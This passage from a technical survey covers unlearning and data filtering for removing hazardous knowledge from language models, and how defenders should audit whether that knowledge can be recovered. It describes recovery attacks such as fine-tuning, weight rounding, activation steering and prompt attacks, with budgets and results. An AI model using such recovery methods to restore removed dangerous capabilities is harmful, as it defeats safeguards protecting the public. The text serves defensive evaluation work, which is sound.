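O'Brien and colleagues' main defence was to filter the pretraining data. Their software kept every document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms and passed the rest to a classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of all documents.

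The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over ten times as much as the defences applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikitext did not raise their scores, as one would expect if there was nothing to bring back. Changing the hidden states raised their multiple-choice scores, but not when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scores 46% on the full WMDP biology test.

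Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models less able to use a passage about the removed subject when it appeared in the prompt, but every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering seems to work better for removing facts than habits. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that some of the resulting models were easier to push into bad behaviour.

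Filtering whole documents is imprecise, since an article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence on food poisoning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered single tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, training ignored the model's predictions for those tokens, and in another it also replaced them with a placeholder. With the placeholder, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Knowledge of biology declined slightly.

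Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, while the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

All of this depends on finding the unwanted text. To allow for mistakes in finding it, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some of the network's weights for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can update only the reserved weights, and text labelled as safe trains the model with those weights switched off. Unlabelled text can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

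The method, Selective Gradient Masking, works because unlabelled text on the subject also tends to update the reserved weights, which already handle it best. When Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a small bilingual model and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, their method removed more of the language than filtering did, though the model's English was a little worse. They also removed biology from a larger model, with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU, 85 million after filtering out biology articles and 92 million after also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method was therefore no harder to reverse than strict filtering, but it kept more of the neighbouring knowledge and used about 6% more compute.

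The newest approach combines filtering with unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removes the most medical fifth of the pretraining text, then uses part of it for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps can repair the damage. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

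| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, reversing DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning as reversing filtering alone. DETER barely reduced performance on general text and reduced it somewhat more on biology. Stronger suppression before the attack did not always last longer. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and in one test Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and gradient ascent share them. The model's loss on medical text rose three times as much as with separate averages, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and restoring the model took less training than with separate averages.

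Every method in the table failed within the attack budget, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood about 300 million tokens. One likely reason is that the experiments measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style long before it can answer questions about medicine. The models also differed in size and in how thoroughly the filter had covered the subject, so the methods cannot be ranked by comparing token counts from different experiments.

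These budgets also apply only to attackers who have suitable text. Medical papers are free to download, but creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a lack of good data, more than a lack of computing power, will limit attackers who want to teach a filtered model something dangerous.

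## How defenders should test an unlearned model

Experiments on removal methods are hard to compare because each uses its own attack, budget and score. A developer testing its own model can set all three in advance. The table gives a seven-step procedure and the error each step prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim: which knowledge, what access the attacker has, what recovery should cost | Passing a test that has little to do with the threat |
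| 2. Prepare the original model, a never-trained control and held-out questions | Mistaking answers the attack supplied for answers it recovered |
| 3. Run tests that add little information first, then stronger ones | Paying for a large audit when a cheap test would have settled the matter |
| 4. Attack the control with the same budget | Counting new learning as leftover knowledge |
| 5. Score written answers and general ability as well as multiple choice | Counting better guessing as recovery, or general damage as removal |
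| 6. Report curves over samples and training steps, with uncertainty | Picking the one budget that gives a convenient result |
| 7. Repeat the tests after changes that users will make | Approving a version of the model that few people will run |

### The claim and the materials

The claim that a model has forgotten Harry Potter is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker's resources and how to measure recovery. For example, the attacker might have the unlearned model's weights, 100 example questions and a day on one graphics card, but not the original model. The testable claim would then be that this attacker cannot get more correct answers to 200 other questions than the same effort would get from a model that never saw the novels.

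Defenders who know what access an attacker has can sometimes tell without testing that an unlearning method will fail. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and suppress answers by adding a prompt or changing how the model picks its words. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can immediately recover the original information from such a model. These methods might still be adequate for a service that offers only a chat window.

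The same paper calls an unlearned model "$\alpha$-effective $\beta$-robust" if its average prediction loss on the forget set is at least $\alpha$ and some audit with access to the weights can bring that loss down to $\beta$ or lower. If the loss is 5 after unlearning and 2 after the audit, the difference of 3 measures the recovery. A better attack might lower the loss further, so $\beta$ doesn't guarantee safety and the word "robust" is misleading. The definition also has no control, even though training on the forgotten answers would lower the loss of almost any model, including one that had never seen them.

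For the second step, the tester needs the original model to confirm that it had the knowledge before unlearning, and a control model never trained on that knowledge to measure how much a model learns from the attack itself. The tester can also check that the attack works by running it on a model known to still contain the knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built by freezing half the layers.

The tester should use separate sets of questions for training the attack, choosing its settings and computing the final score. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for vision-language models, specifies this kind of separation. The tester should also write down the final settings before looking at the questions for the final score. Shi and colleagues recovered far fewer erased cats once they did this.

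### The order of attacks

The first tests should be rephrased questions, repeated sampling, rounding the weights and adding noise. If any of these brings back facts that the control cannot produce, the removal has failed, and a developer who needs only a pass or fail result can stop there. Activation steering and fine-tuning on unrelated data come next. Soft prompts and fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material come last because, although they recover more, they also teach the model more in the process. Measures of hidden states, such as scatter, may help developers decide which of many models to attack first, but they cannot replace an attack.

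Even the simplest tests should vary the form of the question. Lin and colleagues asked their vision-language models about a person's name using a direct question, a paraphrase of it, and a yes-or-no question. They also added hints about the person to the prompt without giving the name.

Developers who offer a model only through a chat window still have reason to test attacks on its weights, because a fine-tuning result can serve as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might extract. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models, and on 64 of them the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a private attack, whose details it kept from most of the research team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The estimate will often be too high, since fine-tuning can teach a model things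 that no prompt would bring out.

Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered less, but they tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success, which suggests that a tester can learn nearly as much from a few attacks of different kinds as from a long list of similar ones. All 65 models came from one base model, so other models may behave differently.

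### Attacking the control

*RUB*, the robust unlearning benchmark of Xuan and Li (2025), shows how much a control can change the meaning of a result. Its attack makes tiny changes to a picture, at most 8 steps on a 255-step colour scale, until the unlearned classifier gives the original model's answer.

In the *RUB* experiments that removed a whole class from CIFAR-100, the attack raised SalUn's accuracy on that class from 4% to 62%, while a model retrained without the class stayed at 0%. The difference is clear, although the retrained model might also have resisted because it had never been trained to output that label. When individual pictures were removed instead, the attack raised SalUn from 89% to 99.9% and the retrained model from 73% to 99.9%. The retrained model had never seen those pictures, so it had no memory of them to recover. The attack evidently pushes almost any picture towards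 its correct class, so it cannot show whether a model remembers a particular one. This result therefore does not support the conclusion in *RUB*'s supplement that even retraining is not robust enough.

The control should get the same attack budget as the unlearned model. Chen, He and colleagues count training steps, examples, the learning rate and the number of weights the attacker may change. The budget should also include the search for good settings. If a tester tries 30 settings on the unlearned model but only the best one on the control, the attack on the control will be weaker, and the difference between the models will look too large.

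### Scoring the answers and the damage

Feng and colleagues found that their optimised string worked much better on multiple-choice letters than on written answers, so they recommend a table covering every combination of model and answer format. They also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. A tester who tries only one format may therefore miss knowledge that another format would recover.

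Automatic scores also need checking. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 language models on TOFU's invented facts in various forms and another 30 on similar text without those facts, then measured how often each score ranked a model with the facts above one without them. ROUGE, which counts shared words, did so 79% of the time. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, did so 95% of the time.

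A metric that works in one setting may not work in another. Dorna and colleagues also tested whether a finding of successful unlearning held up when the models relearned the facts, and ROUGE scored only 0.48 out of 1. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, scored 0.96 in *Open-MMUnlearning*, which uses the same approach on a vision-language model.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a judge model to rate how much of the true answer a response reveals, and counts an attack as successful if the rating is above 0.2. A model that never learned the answer may sometimes pass such a low threshold by guessing, so the tester should score the control's responses the same way.

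In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) counted an attack on an image model as successful only if the picture showed the concept, matched the prompt and looked good. This stricter score lowered one older attack's success rates from 22–70% to 10–32%, and another's to zero. A strict score suits a developer who is worried about convincing pictures, but a looser one is better for detecting leftover knowledge, because even a bad picture of a church shows that the model can draw churches.

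To measure general damage, Che and colleagues combine removal and lost ability in one score:

$$\frac{(W_0 - W_u) - (U_0 - U_u)}{W_0 - 0.25}.$$

$W$ is the share of WMDP biology questions answered correctly, $U$ is the average score on general tests, and the subscripts 0 and $u$ stand for the original and the unlearned model. Dividing by the difference between the original model's accuracy and that of random guessing makes the ideal score 1. GradDiff lowered $W$ from 0.70 to 0.25, the level of random guessing, but it also lowered $U$ from 0.65 to 0.28, so its score was only 0.17. Representation rerouting lowered $W$ to 0.26 with almost no loss of general ability and scored 0.96.

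Testing an unlearned model only on general text can miss damage to related knowledge that the model should have kept. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, on three kinds of text: the material to be removed, related material to be kept, and general text. After RMU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, perplexity was about 10,000 times higher on the WMDP text to be removed and 100 times higher on related text, but unchanged on general text.

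### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has made a model unlearn a subject and tests it on 200 held-out questions. The attack fine-tunes each model for 50 steps on other questions about the subject.

| | Original | Unlearned | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After the attack | not attacked | 60% | 45% |

Unlearning removed 70 points and the attack regained 50, so the raw recovery is $50/70 \approx 71\%$. But the same attack raised the control, which had nothing to recover, by 35 points. Subtracting those 35 points leaves 15, or $15/70 \approx 21\%$ of the gap, as evidence of retained knowledge.

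Dorna and colleagues would divide the gains instead of subtracting them. Their relearning score is the control's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1, which here gives $35/50 = 0.70$. A score of 1 means the unlearned model recovered no more than the control. The score does not show how much capability returned, because gains of 3.5 and 5 points would also give 0.70.

The subtraction assumes that the attack teaches both models equally much and that its teaching adds to whatever the unlearned model remembers. That may be wrong. Suppose instead that the attack teaches a fixed share of the answers a model does not already have. The control lacked 90 points and gained 35, a share of 39%. If the attack first restores $k$ points of old knowledge in the unlearned model and then teaches 39% of the rest,

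$$k + \frac{35}{90}(90 - k) = 50,$$

which gives $k \approx 25$, or 35% of the gap. The data are the same, but the estimate is two thirds higher. The error can also go the other way. If unlearning left the model unusually easy to teach, some of the 15 points would be new learning. The tester should therefore report both gains as well as the difference, and say which assumption the estimate uses.

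The 15-point difference is also uncertain because of chance. If we treat the four scores as independent samples of 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 26. With only 50 questions each, the interval would be about −8 to 38, which includes zero. Because the models all answer the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually narrow the interval.

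Results also vary between training runs, and adding more test questions does not remove this variation. Xuan and Li unlearned with ten different random seeds. After their attack, models unlearned with SalUn averaged 7.1% accuracy on a class removed from CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, so a single run could have suggested either complete removal or a serious leak.

One budget can also mislead. The next table continues the invented audit with shorter and longer attacks.

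| Training steps | Unlearned | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 42% | 18% | 24 |
| 50 | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| 400 | 76% | 74% | 2 |

By the end of the 400-step attack, both models had learned the subject, so that result alone would show almost no retained knowledge. The whole curve shows that the unlearned model reached 42% in 10 steps, while the control needed nearly 50 steps. For repeated sampling, the curve uses the number of answers instead of the number of steps.

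### Testing the versions that people will use

Once the released model has passed, the developer should round its weights, prune it and fine-tune it on ordinary tasks, then repeat the tests that need little compute. Rounding methods differ, so Chen, He and colleagues record which one they used and keep the removed material out of any text used to calibrate it. They also check whether scores on retained questions changed about as much as scores on removed ones. If both rise, rounding may have repaired general damage without restoring the removed material specifically.

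Dorna and colleagues' scoring formula for this test probably has its "before" and "after" labels swapped, so developers should check it before copying it. As printed, it divides the score after rounding by the score before rounding and caps the result at 1. A model whose score for forgotten knowledge tripled after rounding would therefore get full marks.

Processing later deletion requests can also bring back material removed earlier, as Kim and colleagues found with photographs of faces. A company that regularly unlearns data should therefore repeat the tests for earlier requests, or at least a sample of them.

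### When no control exists

Few developers can train a second large model without the removed subject to use as a control. They can instead teach the model invented facts, as TOFU does, and unlearn those. Any model trained before the facts were invented can serve as the control. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the method removes the real subject, because facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove.

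A model that predates the subject is closer to the real case, but it may learn more slowly. A tester can estimate the difference in speed by teaching both models an invented subject. If the older model learns it half as fast, its gain in the main test is probably too low, and subtracting that gain would exaggerate how much the unlearned model retained.

Planted facts can provide a control inside a single model. Before training, the developer invents 200 facts and mixes a random 100 of them into the training data. After unlearning, the attacker trains the model on 50 of the planted facts, and the tester asks it about the other 50 and about the 100 it never saw. Because the planted facts were chosen at random, the two groups should be equally easy to guess. If the model answers 30% of the remaining planted facts correctly and 5% of the unseen ones, some of the planted knowledge survived unlearning.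 The developer has to plant the facts before training, and the result applies directly only to those facts.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) develops a related test for removal procedures. In each run, the developer trains the model on data that includes randomly chosen batches from a pool, unlearns those batches, and gives the resulting model to an auditor, who guesses which batches they were. Accurate guesses give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning.

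A simplified case with one batch and $\delta = 0$ shows why. The unlearned model's probabilities may differ from those of a retrained model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, whether or not the batch was in the training data. The two cases can therefore differ from each other by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, which limits the auditor's accuracy to

$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

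If the auditor is right 75% of the time over many runs, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.55$. Every run requires training and unlearning a model again, so the audit is practical only for small models. It also tests the unlearning procedure rather than a particular released model.

### Costs and overfitting

An audit with ten attacks, two models and five random seeds takes 100 runs. Saving each model at several points provides the training curves with little extra compute, and the tests that need little compute take minutes. Training the control usually takes the most compute. A developer that expects many deletion requests could train one control without a pool of material that people are likely to ask it to remove, then reuse that control across requests.

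A test suite becomes less useful once developers choose models by their scores on it. *Open-MMUnlearning* selects the best version of each removal method by its average score for forgetting and general ability, using the same questions it reports results on, so those results are somewhat optimistic. The results of its recovery attacks are more trustworthy because they played no part in the selection. Training a model directly against a measure makes the measure even less useful, as Song and colleagues found with J-Access. Developers should keep some questions and at least one attack hidden from whoever designs the removal, much as the UK AI Security Institute did with its private attack.

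Summary scores can also mislead. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, the robustness score is 0.759 for a model that has unlearned nothing, 0.776 for one that never saw the data, and 0.881 for one that gradient ascent has nearly destroyed. The overall score ranks two unlearned models, at 0.647, above the model that never saw the data, at 0.638. Chen, He and colleagues warn that this ranking depends on how they combine the component scores. Anyone choosing a method would do better to compare each component score with that of the model that never saw the data.

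The forgetting score in *OpenUnlearning* has a related problem. GradDiff gets the highest score, 0.97, while the retrained model gets only 0.31, a sign that GradDiff removed too much. The privacy score corrects for this by rewarding similarity to the retrained model, and GradDiff ranks last on it.

### Published suites and official guidance

No suite covers the whole procedure, but a developer can combine parts of several.

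| Suite | What it covers | Reference model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues | Language models; relearning, rounding and probes; more than 450 public models | Retrained, for relearning |
| *Open-MMUnlearning* | Vision-language models; changes to weights, prompts and pictures | Original and retrained, for all kinds of attack |
| Xuan and Li | Image classifiers and generators; 15 removal methods | Retrained, for classifiers |
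| Che and colleagues | WMDP biology; five prompt attacks and six on weights or hidden states | Original |

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* offers a good set of tests for a smaller audit: repeated sampling, brief relearning, a test for whether particular text was in the training data, and an optimised string tried on held-out questions. The relearning attack trains on the forget set, so it needs a control.

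Before Lee, Kim and Jo tested how rounding and relearning affected their scores, they excluded models that had lost too much general ability. Developers who compare removal methods should do the same, because a badly damaged model can look resistant to recovery.

Official guidance is about deleting data in general. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, reviewed how organisations handle erasure requests. According to *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, organisations should verify that erasure has occurred and be able to demonstrate it. A company that applied this advice to a trained model would still have to choose its own tests.

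*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats demonstrating removal as a separate goal from forgetting the data and preserving other knowledge. It compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to the same answer. A large difference shows that the provider changed how the model responds to the data, which may be useful evidence for the person who requested its removal. The difference does not show that the data is gone from the weights, because suppressing the data without removing it would also change these probabilities.

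In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), the RAND researchers Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that current evaluations suit closed models and overlook risks specific to public weights. They reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the practices they propose, and most followed none. This suggests that few developers test their open models as thoroughly as Che and colleagues did.

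NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from an AI system. For dangerous knowledge, uplift is closer to the real concern than the model's score on a quiz.

### What each result permits

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. "Control" means a never-trained model attacked in the same way with the same budget.

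| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The model fails direct questions, and nobody has attacked it | It does not answer these questions in this form |
| Rounding, noise or rephrasing restores specific facts that the control cannot produce | The facts were still in the weights, and the removal failed |
| Fine-tuning restores more held-out facts than in the control, and the confidence interval excludes zero | Some knowledge probably survived; the amount depends on how the tester separates it from new learning |
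| The model and the control recover equally at every budget, and the attack works on a model that still has the knowledge | This attack found no leftover knowledge, within the margin of error |
| The model recovers less than the control | It resists this attack; the cause may be avoidance or damage |
| The score rises, but there is no control | The attacker can obtain these answers; their source is unknown |
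| Multiple-choice scores rise, but written answers do not improve | The model chooses options better; nobody has shown that it can supply the information |
| The attack recovers little, and general ability has collapsed | The model is damaged; the test says nothing about selective removal |
| Every attack fails, and nobody has checked that they work on a model with the knowledge | These attacks failed on this model |
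| The released model passes, but its 4-bit version does not | The removal failed, although the full-precision model hides the knowledge from the tests it passed |
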